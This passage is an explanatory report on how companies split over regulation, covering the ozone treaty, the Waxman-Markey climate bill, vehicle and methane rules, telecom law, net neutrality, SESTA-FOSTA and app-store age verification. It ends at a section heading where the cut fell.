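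The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to the long-term trend, because weather affects it so much. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. One of the scientists who measured the hole estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting material as it did in 2000.

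The treaty's role in this improvement is easier to establish than the 2009 tobacco law's role in the decline in smoking, because CFCs have no significant natural source and scientists can measure both the chemicals and the ozone.

### Replacements that needed controls of their own

HCFCs, the producers' preferred substitutes for CFCs, destroy less ozone but still destroy some. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with them, and in 1990 it told Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could replace CFCs in every use. Congress still voted for an eventual ban on HCFC-22. The producers had more success in the treaty negotiations, where they and the refrigeration industry won long deadlines for HCFCs.

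Their best argument was that users who couldn't buy HCFCs would keep using CFCs, which did more damage to the ozone layer. In 1995 the treaty's technical panel, which included industry experts, accepted that phasing out HCFCs by 2015 was feasible but judged the cost too high to justify, because equipment would last well beyond that date.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as HFC-134a, contain no chlorine and don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked only in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

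Hydrocarbons were another option for household refrigerators. In 1992 Greenpeace and a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer agreed to build ten refrigerators cooled by them. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market, and more than a billion such refrigerators are now in use worldwide, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance. American safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a.

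Hydrocarbons are flammable, so they weren't an obvious replacement everywhere, and large commercial systems continued to rely on HCFCs and HFCs. The switch to HFCs also helped the climate at first, because CFC-12, the main refrigerant they replaced, traps several times as much heat per pound. The harm from the producers' strategy is therefore the warming that an earlier move to other technologies would have prevented, which nobody can calculate precisely.

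DuPont later also backed the phaseout of HFCs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager explaining that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Limits on supply raise the price of the old chemical and then create demand for the new one.

### Why the conditions were favorable

Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, so if one of them switched sides, it could change what governments thought possible. The companies also expected to supply the replacements. None of the treaty's leading supporters among them depended on CFCs, which brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and 0.5 percent of Hoechst's. The treaty threatened a product but not the companies themselves, so this was not the kind of "existential" dispute that Colgan and colleagues describe.

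The costs to users were also manageable. CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's price, so even a much more expensive substitute added little to what buyers paid, as long as manufacturers had time to redesign their equipment.

Measurable harm helped make the rule stricter. Two weeks after the treaty was signed, scientists had evidence of chlorine monoxide in the air over Antarctica, and in 1988 they had evidence of ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Companies that had asked for proof before accepting controls found it increasingly hard to say there was none.

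Finally, the treaty penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later some products that contained them, so a producer couldn't easily escape the limits by moving to a country outside the treaty and exporting to members. This removed much of the handicap that exempt foreign competitors create in Kennard's model.

Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the same conditions would hold for climate policy. They expected the costs of limiting greenhouse gases to fall heavily on particular industries, and the benefits to be spread too widely to give many companies a strong reason to fight for them.

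## Supporters and opponents of one bill: energy and cars

In 2009, the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which tested Maxwell and Briscoe's doubts about climate policy. The bill is usually called Waxman-Markey, after its sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It is the climate bill that divided Alcoa and Noranda, and the only bill to pass either house of Congress that would cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions.

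### A cap with tradable permits

Under the bill, the government would have issued one permit for each ton of greenhouse gas that covered companies could emit, with fewer permits each year. According to EPA (2009), emissions under the cap would have had to fall to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. Companies could have traded permits, saved unused ones and, within limits, borrowed them from later years.

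Trading permits makes the same cut in emissions cheaper. Suppose two power companies each emit 100 tons and receive 80 permits. One can cut emissions for $10 a ton, the other for $40. If each cuts 20 tons, they spend $1,000 between them. If the first instead cuts 40 tons for $400 and sells its 20 spare permits to the second for $25 each, each company ends up $300 better off and total emissions are the same.

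The number of permits determines how far emissions fall, and the way the government distributes them determines who gets the money they are worth. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Distribution of Allowances under the American Clean Energy and Security Act (Waxman-Markey)* (2009) uses this point to explain why a free permit does no more damage to the climate than one sold at auction. But a free permit can be very profitable, because a cap makes energy from fossil fuels scarcer and more expensive, and an energy producer can charge the higher price even if its permits cost it nothing. Companies bargained hardest over how the bill would distribute permits.

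### The partnership's blueprint

The U.S. Climate Action Partnership began in January 2007. The journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley write that the fossil fuel industry had helped defeat earlier cap-and-trade bills in the Senate, and that environmental groups decided to negotiate with industry instead of attacking it. Members paid $100,000 a year and committed their chief executives to long negotiations. By January 2009, 26 companies and five environmental groups had agreed on a plan (NRDC, *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation*, 2009). The companies included General Electric, DuPont, Alcoa, the power companies Duke Energy, Exelon and PG&E, the oil companies BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips, and the three Detroit carmakers.

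The plan, USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009), and the bill that passed the House five months later were close:

| | Partnership's blueprint | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2020, compared with 2005 | 14 to 20 percent lower | 17 percent lower |
| Emissions in 2030 | 42 percent lower | 42 percent lower |
| Emissions in 2050 | 80 percent lower | 83 percent lower |
| Offsets (credits for cuts outside the cap) | 2 billion tons a year at first, 3 billion at most | Up to 2 billion tons a year |
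| Free permits | A "significant portion" at first, then a phaseout | 75 percent through 2026, then fewer |

The House set a slightly stricter long-term target than the companies had asked for. Their influence is easier to see in the free permits, because President Obama's first budget had assumed that the government would sell all the permits.

Like the supporting firms, Democrats from coal and manufacturing districts won concessions. The sponsors' first draft required a 20 percent cut by 2020, and they lowered it to 17 percent while bargaining with these Democrats. Both figures fell within the partnership's range.

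### Companies on both sides

ExxonMobil, the refiners Valero and Tesoro, and Southern Company, a large coal-burning utility, opposed the bill. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers also opposed it. The World Resources Institute, a member of the partnership, describes both groups as longstanding opponents of climate policy.

Costs explain much of which companies took which side. Exelon generated more than 90 percent of its power from nuclear plants, and the research firm Point Carbon estimated that it would gain the equivalent of 36 percent of its operating income from the bill. Southern faced the highest compliance costs of any utility. Duke got nearly 70 percent of its power from coal and American Electric Power got 84 percent, yet both supported a cap.

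These coal-burning companies expected some form of regulation. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that existing law covered greenhouse gases, so if Congress failed to act, the EPA could regulate them without giving out free permits. Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, compared the choice to seeing a parade form, when you can let it walk over you or get in front and pretend it is yours. The companies' support fits Hacker and Pierson's account of firms that back a weak rule to avoid a strict one. Grumbach (2015) takes a similar view of the partnership in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists* and criticizes scholars who assume that companies prefer market-based regulation to no regulation.

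Like BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips were members of the partnership that also paid dues to the American Petroleum Institute, which organized rallies against the bill in August 2009. Skocpol (2013) argues in *Naming the Problem* that this made the partnership lopsided. Companies could "double their bottom-line bets" by negotiating a favorable bill while their trade associations attacked it. The environmental groups had committed themselves entirely to a deal, so they kept making concessions on free permits and offsets.

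Some companies gave up memberships. Duke left the manufacturers' association and a coal power lobby in 2009. In September three utilities, PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon, quit the Chamber over climate policy, after a Chamber official called for a public trial of the evidence for global warming. Apple followed in October. Nike left the Chamber's board but remained a member, and General Electric stayed while saying that the Chamber didn't speak for it on climate. Leaving was a stronger signal than endorsing the bill, because the company lost a powerful ally on taxes, trade and other issues. But the Chamber, which spent about $145 million on lobbying on all subjects that year, hardly needed those companies' dues and didn't change its position.

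The partnership lost members too. BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar quit on February 16, 2010. Four weeks earlier, Scott Brown, a Republican, had won a Senate election in Massachusetts, which deprived Democrats of the 60th vote they needed to overcome a filibuster. The timing suggests that the companies saw less reason to support a bill that was no longer likely to pass. ConocoPhillips said it left because the House bill treated refiners unfairly. That complaint had some basis, since refiners would have needed permits for the fuel their customers burned as well as for their own plants, but they got only about 2 percent of the permits free. The blueprint had recommended making refiners responsible for their customers' emissions, so ConocoPhillips had accepted that burden before it knew how few free permits refiners would get.

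### Who would have gained from the free permits

Over the life of the program, the bill would have given away 60 percent of the permits and auctioned the rest. Estimates of who would have benefited differ widely. The Pew Center calculated that 58 percent of the permits' value would go to consumers. Keohane (2009), an economist at the Environmental Defense Fund, told a Senate committee that households would get 43 percent. Both organizations belonged to the partnership. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Senate Can Strengthen Climate Legislation by Reducing Corporate Welfare* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that households would get 31 percent in 2020 and businesses 51 percent.

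The estimates differ partly because they cover different years. Payments to households would have grown later in the program, so an estimate for 2020 leaves most of them out. The Pew Center also included businesses that buy electricity among consumers. This matters because 45.5 percent of the permits in 2020 would have gone to local electricity and gas utilities, which had to pass the value on to their customers. Businesses bought over 60 percent of the energy those utilities delivered. The budget office expected businesses to keep their share as profit rather than lower their prices, because the rebates would have reduced the fixed part of their bills and companies set prices according to the costs that change with output.

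Share prices also reflected the value of free permits. The bill would have given them to manufacturers in industries that faced foreign competition and spent more than 5 percent of the value of their shipments on energy. Meng (2016), in *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*, compared companies just above that threshold with similar ones just below it. Meng estimates that if the bill had become law, those above the threshold would have gained 7 to 9 percentage points more in share value. The gap opened in early 2009, was widest around the House vote and disappeared as the bill failed.

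A company qualified for these permits through its industry's figures for 2004 to 2006, whichever side it took on the bill, so they weren't a reward for support. Meng found no jump in lobbying at the 5 percent line. Aluminum was one of the industries the permits were meant to protect, but Noranda still opposed the bill.

### From the House to the Senate

On June 26, 2009, the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have failed without the votes of eight Republicans, because 44 Democrats voted against it. Many of those Democrats represented places that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry.

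Democrats held 60 Senate seats for only a few months and couldn't count on all 60 votes for a climate bill. Their best hope of Republican support was Lindsey Graham, who joined the negotiations in November 2009 and withdrew in April 2010. The same month, a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made it harder to offer oil-state senators more drilling in exchange for their votes. On July 22, the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without holding a vote.

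### How Meng and Rode measured the effect of lobbying

To estimate how much corporate lobbying contributed to this failure, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode needed to know what each company stood to gain or lose. They combined share prices with prices from a betting market rather than relying on the companies' public statements (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*).

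From May 2009 to the end of 2010, the website Intrade let people bet on whether the United States would establish a cap-and-trade system by December 31, 2010. On a scale where a winning bet pays $1, a price of 40 cents suggests that bettors saw a 40 percent chance. If θ is that chance, investors should value a company at

value = θ × (value with the law) + (1 − θ) × (value without it)

If a company would be worth $10 billion without the law and $9 billion with it, its shares should be worth $9.6 billion when the law has a 40 percent chance of passing and $9.5 billion when the chance is 50 percent. An economist who sees the chance rise by 10 percentage points and the company lose $100 million in value can therefore infer that investors expect the law to cost it $1 billion. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so the economist has to separate those out statistically, using data from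 many trading days.

Meng and Rode then matched these gains and losses with lobbying reports. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending at the time. Those with more at stake tended to spend more, whether they expected to gain or lose.

Spending alone doesn't show influence, so Meng and Rode used a model. It assumes that each company lobbies in its own financial interest and that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In such a model, a company stops spending roughly when another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If a company with $1 billion at stake stops there, its last $1 million must have changed the bill's chance of passing by about a tenth of a percentage point. If another company spends the same amount with only $500 million at stake, its last $1 million must have had twice the effect.

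By this reasoning, companies that expected losses lobbied more effectively than those that expected gains. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent, which is the 13-point drop cited in headlines. Multiplying 13 percent by the $467 billion of climate damage that the bill was expected to prevent gives about $60 billion.

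The estimate assumes, among other things, that the betting market reflected what investors believed. Meng's 2016 paper on free permits, which used the same market, reports that 143 people traded a total of $190,000 worth of contracts. The contract also didn't name Waxman-Markey, although Congress was seriously considering only that bill and its Senate versions. McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, notes that the study left out private companies and advocacy groups, although listed companies accounted for about 86 percent of the spending. The excluded private companies include Koch Industries, whose owners funded much of the campaign against the bill.

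A more serious problem is that the study sorted companies by their expected gains, not by the side they took. It counted Duke, American Electric Power and Ford as losers, although all three supported a cap or belonged to the partnership. By McMahon's figures, Duke spent $9.6 million on lobbying and American Electric Power spent $14.1 million. If they spent that money on getting more free permits in a bill they wanted to pass, the model misclassified it as an attempt to kill the bill. The study is therefore better evidence for the greater influence of companies with something to lose than for the greater influence of companies that opposed the bill.

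The model may also overestimate the losers' influence. Managers who dread a loss more than they value an equal gain will spend more to avoid it, and in the model that extra spending would look like more effective lobbying. Meng and Rode suggested other reasons for the difference, such as better organization or information among the losers, but couldn't test them.

Meng and Rode's estimate is far larger than the average effect Kang found for energy policies, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because few policies attract $700 million of lobbying. Meng and Rode also calculated that lawmakers could have raised the bill's chances by giving more free permits to the companies that lobbied hardest against it. That might be risky, because in Kennard's model, compensating opponents can lead their competitors to stop supporting the bill.

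### Skocpol's explanation

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, puts less weight on corporate lobbying and more on the Republican Party. The partnership assumed that companies had so much influence over Republicans that winning over executives would win Republican votes. But conservative activists and donors had already made opposition to climate policy a test of loyalty. John McCain, who had sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, stopped supporting cap-and-trade, and no Republican senator supported any version of the bill.

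Skocpol compares this campaign with the one for health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010. Supporters of health reform had also bargained with industry, but the coalition Health Care for America Now had spent $47 million organizing unions and community groups in dozens of states to press their own representatives. Climate funders spent far more, mostly on expert negotiation and vague advertising. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families that the policy would cost them up to $3,100 a year. When the Senate talks collapsed, nobody outside Washington was in a position to demand that Democrats pass the bill.

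One reply is that health reform was easier to pass. It offered insurance to more than 30 million people, and Democrats had wanted it for decades, even if they disagreed about the details. A climate bill would have raised energy prices for most voters right away, while its benefits would have come much later. Skocpol acknowledges that the 60-vote rule and regional divisions among Democrats were an insurmountable barrier, so it is doubtful that better organizing would have been enough.

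Skocpol also doubts that the recession caused the bill to fail, since health reform passed during the same slump. But Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) cites research showing that online searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising. Its author, an economist, and his colleagues also found that conservative representatives of poor, high-carbon districts didn't vote for carbon regulation. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* adds that environmentalists relaxed after the House vote, just as Tea Party activists were filling legislators' town hall meetings.

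The two explanations are partly compatible. By Meng and Rode's estimate, the bill would still have had a 45 percent chance of failing without any corporate lobbying, so party politics could also have played a large part. But the explanations imply different remedies. Meng and Rode would give permits to companies that expect losses, so that they drop their opposition. Skocpol would return the money from permits to citizens as an equal dividend, to give voters a reason to defend the law. Industry support helped the bill through the House, where it needed only a majority. It helped much less in the Senate, where the bill lacked the votes of politicians who had more to fear from their own party's voters than from companies like General Electric.

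### Carmakers and the California deal

ConocoPhillips supported a cap for about three years. The carmakers' record covers a longer period, and it includes three changes of president.

Federal law lets California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the rest of the country if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy them. In 2011 the major carmakers accepted a federal target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. General Motors and Chrysler had recently survived on government loans, and the alternative was a separate California standard that 13 other states would have followed. When Donald Trump became president, the industry asked him to relax the target.

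The Trump administration went further than the car industry wanted. It proposed to freeze the emissions standards and revoke California's waiver to set its own, which risked years of lawsuits and possibly a divided national market. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a compromise with California to cut emissions by 3.7 percent a year through 2026. That was less than the roughly 5 percent the existing rules required but more than the 1.5 percent the administration eventually chose. The four companies also agreed to apply the deal nationwide and not to challenge the state's authority.

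The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies and later dropped it. In October 2019, GM, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota, Hyundai, Nissan and others went to court on the administration's side.

Fuel economy explains only some of these choices. GM and Fiat Chrysler had the least efficient fleets, so they had the most to gain from weaker rules. Honda, which signed the deal, had one of the most efficient fleets, but so did Hyundai, which backed the administration. Trade is the most likely explanation, because Trump was threatening tariffs on imported cars and parts, and companies that relied on imports had reason not to anger him.

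The sides changed again after the next election. GM left the lawsuit in November 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden defeated Trump, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor, Stellantis, withdrew by February 2021. The efficiency of their cars had changed little in that time. The companies that had made the deal kept supporting California's authority. In 2022 Ford, Honda, BMW, Volkswagen and Volvo, which had since joined the deal, went to court to defend the restored waiver against a challenge by Republican-led states and fuel producers.

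That support had limits. In 2022 California adopted a much stricter rule, which required zero-emission vehicles to make up 35 percent of new cars in the 2026 model year and all of them by 2035, with plug-in hybrids allowed to count for part of the total. Eleven other states adopted the rule, but only about a tenth of new cars sold nationwide in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrid. The carmakers' main trade association, which included all the signatories of the original deal, urged Congress to cancel the waiver for the new rule. GM, which had announced in 2021 that it aimed to stop selling gasoline cars by 2035, asked its office staff to lobby senators.

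Congress canceled the waiver in May 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets a simple majority in each house overturn a recent federal rule. The House voted 246 to 164, with 35 Democrats in favor, and the Senate 51 to 44. Trump signed the measure on June 12, along with two others that canceled waivers for trucks. California and ten other states sued, arguing that a waiver isn't a rule, so the act didn't apply. The Senate parliamentarian had reached the same conclusion.

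The measures didn't repeal the part of the Clean Air Act that allows waivers, but the Congressional Review Act bars the EPA from approving substantially the same rule again without new legislation. In February 2026 the EPA also repealed all federal greenhouse gas limits for cars.

In 2019, Ford and Honda agreed to a moderate standard that gasoline cars and hybrids could largely meet. The 2022 rule would have required them to sell mostly electric cars within a few years, so it would be unfair to say they simply abandoned their earlier position. But despite their earlier support, they didn't defend California when it asked for more, and a trade association's united opposition helped give 35 House Democrats a reason to vote against the state.

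### Oil companies and methane

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. The American Petroleum Institute sued over the EPA's first methane limits for new oil and gas sites in 2016. When the Trump administration moved to repeal the limits in 2019, the institute and many smaller producers favored repeal, but ExxonMobil, Shell and BP asked the administration to keep regulating methane.

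The large companies had commercial reasons. They could spread the cost of detecting leaks over many productive wells and sell the gas they saved, while a small producer might have to close an old well that barely made money. They were also promoting natural gas as a cleaner alternative to coal, and leaks weakened that argument.

Their support held up better than the carmakers' after the threat of regulation faded. They defended methane limits while the government was trying to remove them, though they could easily have stayed silent. By 2021 the institute had also accepted direct federal regulation, and Congress restored the limits that year with three Republican votes in the Senate. In January 2026 the institute's president said it opposed ending the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases from industrial sites such as wells but favored ending it for cars. The EPA's repeal the following month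 covered only vehicles.

The industry still fought for easier terms. It opposed a fee on excess methane that Congress created in 2022, and in 2025 Congress postponed the fee until 2034. It also supported delaying the EPA's stricter 2024 rule, the first to cover existing wells, and the EPA moved several deadlines to 2027. Large oil companies have consistently supported having a federal methane rule, but they haven't supported each new version or prompt enforcement.

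### When investment makes support last

Political scientists call it policy feedback when a law changes the interests of the people it affects. If the law is repealed, a company that has already paid to comply gets nothing back, while a competitor that delayed avoids the expense. The first company may therefore defend a rule it once fought.

Many American power companies opposed a 2012 limit on mercury from coal plants, but by 2018 the industry had spent more than $18 billion on complying. When the Trump administration reconsidered the rule's legal basis, the companies' trade associations asked it to keep the standard. Utilities usually recover such costs through state-approved rates, and customers could have challenged those rates if the equipment was no longer required by law.

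New assets can have the same effect even when a company buys them for other reasons. The utility Dominion cut coal from 47.5 to 15 percent of its generation between 2006 and 2017, largely because gas had become cheap, and it went to court to defend the Clean Power Plan. American Electric Power, which still got about 70 percent of its power from coal, opposed the plan even though it had supported cap-and-trade. Its earlier support had depended on free permits and the fear of something worse, so it didn't extend to a rule that offered less.

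Having already invested in compliance does not lead a company to support a rule if complying remains expensive. A mercury filter has modest running costs once a plant has installed it, but an electric car factory helps a company meet a sales quota only if people buy the cars. Ford was losing billions of dollars a year on its electric models when Congress canceled California's waiver. If the rule had stayed, Ford would have had to take further losses or buy compliance credits from a competitor. In December 2025, Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges, mostly from scaling back its electric plans.

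That competitor was often Tesla, which earned nearly $2.8 billion from selling regulatory credits in 2024. In 2025, Tesla asked the EPA to keep the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases from cars, even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump, who wanted to remove it.

Investment also creates little support for a rule that companies expect to disappear. Each incoming administration since 2017 has reversed federal policy on car emissions, while a new model takes several years to develop. A carmaker that doubts a standard will last may delay spending to meet it, and so have less reason to defend it later.

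## Firms push the burden onto a rival: telecom and internet platforms

Tesla had to meet the same California standards that made other carmakers buy its credits, but telephone and internet companies have often backed rules that would mainly bind a different kind of company in the same business. Their earliest fights were about access to markets rather than safety, and both sides could afford to keep fighting for decades.

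### The 1996 Telecommunications Act

In 1984 an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T, the national telephone monopoly. AT&T kept its long-distance service, where MCI and Sprint were starting to compete with it. Seven regional companies, the Bells, took over local service, where they had almost no competition. The settlement barred the Bells from offering long-distance service. By the 1990s the long-distance companies and the Bells each wanted to enter the other's market while protecting their own.

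In the six months before Congress acted, the Bells gave $2.3 million to congressional campaigns and the three largest long-distance carriers gave $2.1 million, according to Safari Books Online's *Impact of the Telecommunications Act of 1996*. Small carriers were also pressed to donate. The Los Angeles Times' *Reform Bill Prompts a Frenzy of Lobbying* reports that the head of a Californian long-distance association told members to give $100,000 or risk a bill that would let new competitors into their business. Telephone, cable and broadcasting committees shifted their donations toward Republicans after the party won Congress. They gave 53 percent to Democrats in early 1993 but 73 percent to Republicans in early 1995, according to Lightwave's *Checks, lies and videotape*.

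The Act passed in February 1996 by 414 votes to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate. It let a Bell sell long-distance service to its local customers once it had opened its local network to competitors. The Bell had to meet a 14-point checklist, which included leasing out parts of its network, such as the wire into a customer's house, at prices based on cost. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would decide whether the Bell had met the checklist. Each side gave up protection of its own market to gain access to the other's. Congress left the hardest question, how much a lease should cost, to the FCC.

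So the fight moved to the FCC and the courts. The FCC chose a pricing method that favored competitors, and the Bells sued. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority over prices in 1999 and its method in 2002. SBC, one of the Bells, persuaded a Texas judge that the limits on long distance were unconstitutional, but an appeals court reversed the decision. No Bell won permission to offer long distance in its own region until December 1999. In 2002 the Bells got the House to pass a bill that would have freed their broadband services from many of the Act's conditions. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee called it "blasphemy", according to eWeek's *Bells Win Round 1*, and it died in the Senate.

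The Bells won their most important victory in 2004, when an appeals court threw out leasing rules that AT&T and MCI needed to sell local service. The Bush administration declined to appeal. AT&T soon stopped seeking new household customers. By early 2006, two of the Bells, SBC and Verizon, had bought AT&T and MCI respectively.

By then lobbying spending was no longer even. Verizon alone had spent more than $77 million since 1998, and the former Bells together had far outspent AT&T, the Center for Public Integrity found. It also found that 13 of the 15 staff members most involved in drafting the Act became lobbyists. The Bells probably also benefited from owning the local wires, because each year of litigation hurt the companies that wanted to lease those wires more than it hurt the Bells. Four years after the Act, an article published by the Cato Institute observed that politicians, regulators,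 activists and executives were each blaming someone else for the Act's results.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules bar internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, or favoring some websites over others in return for payment. AT&T, Verizon and Comcast fought strict versions of these rules. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Netflix supported them, because providers could otherwise charge websites for access to the providers' customers.

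This was mostly a dispute between two industries that need each other, so it only loosely fits the definition of a split. Neither side was fully united. Sprint told the FCC in 2015 that strict regulation, if applied lightly, wouldn't stop it from investing, while equipment makers such as Cisco and Intel sided with the large carriers. In 2010 Google joined Verizon in proposing to exempt wireless service from most of the rules. Netflix's chief executive said in 2017 that the company was now big enough to get the deals it wanted, which suggests its interest in the rules had faded as its bargaining power grew.

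The legal question was whether broadband is a "telecommunications service", which the FCC can regulate much like a telephone line, or an "information service", which it can barely regulate.

| Year | FCC decision | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Classified cable internet as an information service | Upheld it in 2005 |
| 2010 | Adopted net neutrality rules without changing the classification | Struck down most of them in 2014 |
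| 2015 | Reclassified broadband as telecommunications and adopted strict rules | Upheld them in 2016 |
| 2017 | Repealed the rules | Largely upheld the repeal in 2019, but let states pass their own rules |
| 2024 | Restored the rules | Suspended them in August 2024 and struck them down in January 2025 |

Courts could approve opposite decisions because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then decided for itself that broadband is an information service (Congressional Research Service, *No More Deference*, 2025). Future federal rules would require clear authority from Congress, and the law firm Perkins Coie thinks Congress is unlikely to grant it soon. State laws in California and Washington still apply, and the firm notes that they influence what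 providers do nationwide.

The two rich lobbies produced four reversals rather than a settlement, partly because each could block the other's bills in Congress. In 2018 the Senate voted to cancel the repeal, but the House never took up the measure. In 2019 the House voted to restore the rules, and the Senate ignored the bill. Policy at the FCC swung with changes in party control, because the president's party normally holds three of the five seats. A side that had just lost there could hope to win everything after the next election, and the side that had just won had no reason to compromise.

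In 1996 nearly every large telephone company had a reason to bargain, because they all wanted to change the arrangement under which a federal judge supervised the markets they could enter. Net neutrality also created little of the policy feedback that led power companies to defend the mercury rule. Carriers could comply largely by not interfering with traffic, so they had no expensive equipment whose value depended on keeping net neutrality in place.

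### Sex trafficking and the break among internet firms

The 1996 law also contained Section 230, which generally protects a website from lawsuits over what its users post. Backpage, the largest American site for sex advertisements, relied on this protection, and in 2016 an appeals court rejected a suit by three women whom traffickers had advertised there when they were minors. The next year senators introduced a bill to let victims sue websites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking, and to let state prosecutors charge those sites. The final law is known as SESTA-FOSTA, after the Senate and House bills it combined.

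Manhattan's district attorney, Cy Vance, made a serious argument for the bill when he said his office could convict traffickers but "cannot pursue the websites that profited from the ads", according to The New Republic. The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook and Amazon, at first opposed the bill, warning that broad liability would expose sites that were trying to remove illegal posts.

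Oracle, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise backed the bill. They mainly sold software and equipment to other businesses and hosted few public posts, so they had little to lose by supporting it. Oracle had also been suing Google for years over software copyright. These facts make Oracle's endorsement weak evidence that websites could easily operate under the law, though they don't show that its executives were indifferent to trafficking.

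Internet companies stopped jointly opposing the trafficking bill in November 2017. Senators narrowed its definition of knowingly assisting trafficking, the Internet Association endorsed the new text, and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, publicly supported it. Facebook, Google and Twitter had testified to Congress that same week about Russian propaganda on their sites, so they had reason to seek its goodwill. Facebook could also afford thousands of moderators. Engine, which represents start-ups, and the Wikimedia Foundation kept objecting.

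A Senate committee approved the bill days later. The House passed a broader version in February 2018 by 388 votes to 25, and the Senate agreed in March by 97 to 2. With margins that large, the bill could probably have passed without Facebook's support. The industry's negotiations probably affected the bill's wording and speed more than whether it passed, although the House later changed the wording by adding a new federal crime of running a website with intent to promote prostitution.

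Senator Ron Wyden, a co-author of Section 230, had warned in a speech that the law would be ineffective and have harmful unintended consequences (quoted in Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230*, 2021). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later found in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision, and no court had awarded victims restitution or damages under it. The Justice Department usually charged such sites with racketeering or money laundering instead, and had brought at least 11 cases since 2014, Reason reports. Section 230 had never blocked federal criminal charges, and federal agents seized Backpage five days before the president signed the law.

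GAO also found that investigators had more trouble gathering evidence because sites had moved overseas and adopted complex payment systems. It attributed the upheaval to both the new law and the seizure of Backpage.

The same problem affects studies of sex workers. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, nearly three-quarters of online respondents reported greater economic instability after the two events, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Many had used websites to screen customers before meeting them. The survey reached only about 100 online workers, who volunteered to take part, so it is good evidence of how harm occurred but not of how common it was.

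Small and medium-sized sites changed the most. Craigslist closed its American personal ads two days after the Senate vote because it didn't want to risk the rest of its business. Facebook had no comparable section to close, but in 2021 the Texas Supreme Court cited the law's change to Section 230 when it let trafficking victims pursue claims against the company. Federal courts have since read the law narrowly, and one upheld it in 2023 on that basis.

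### Who should check a child's age

In late 2023, soon after dozens of states had sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, for harming young users, the company called for a law requiring app stores to get parents' approval before children download apps. The duty would fall mainly on Apple and Google, because almost all American phones use one of their app stores. Fortune (2023) reported that in a poll Meta commissioned, 79 percent of parents said they wanted to approve downloads.

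Meta compares an app store to a liquor store that checks customers' IDs. Its best argument is that a parent could give consent in one place and a teenager wouldn't have to prove their age to dozens of companies. Apple replies that the app store is more like a mall and that Meta is the liquor store. Google argues that Meta's proposals would create new privacy risks for minors without addressing the harms that worry lawmakers, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

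Any company that checks users' ages faces a technical problem. A user can show a government ID, which leaves whoever checks it with a sensitive record, or take a video selfie from which software estimates their age. The gaming site Roblox says its estimates are accurate to within one or two years for users between about 5 and 25, but Fortune (2026) reports that experts doubt the reliability of such tools, especially for women and some racial groups. Even an error of two years could make a 12-year-old appear to be 14, which is old enough for most social media.

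#### The campaigns

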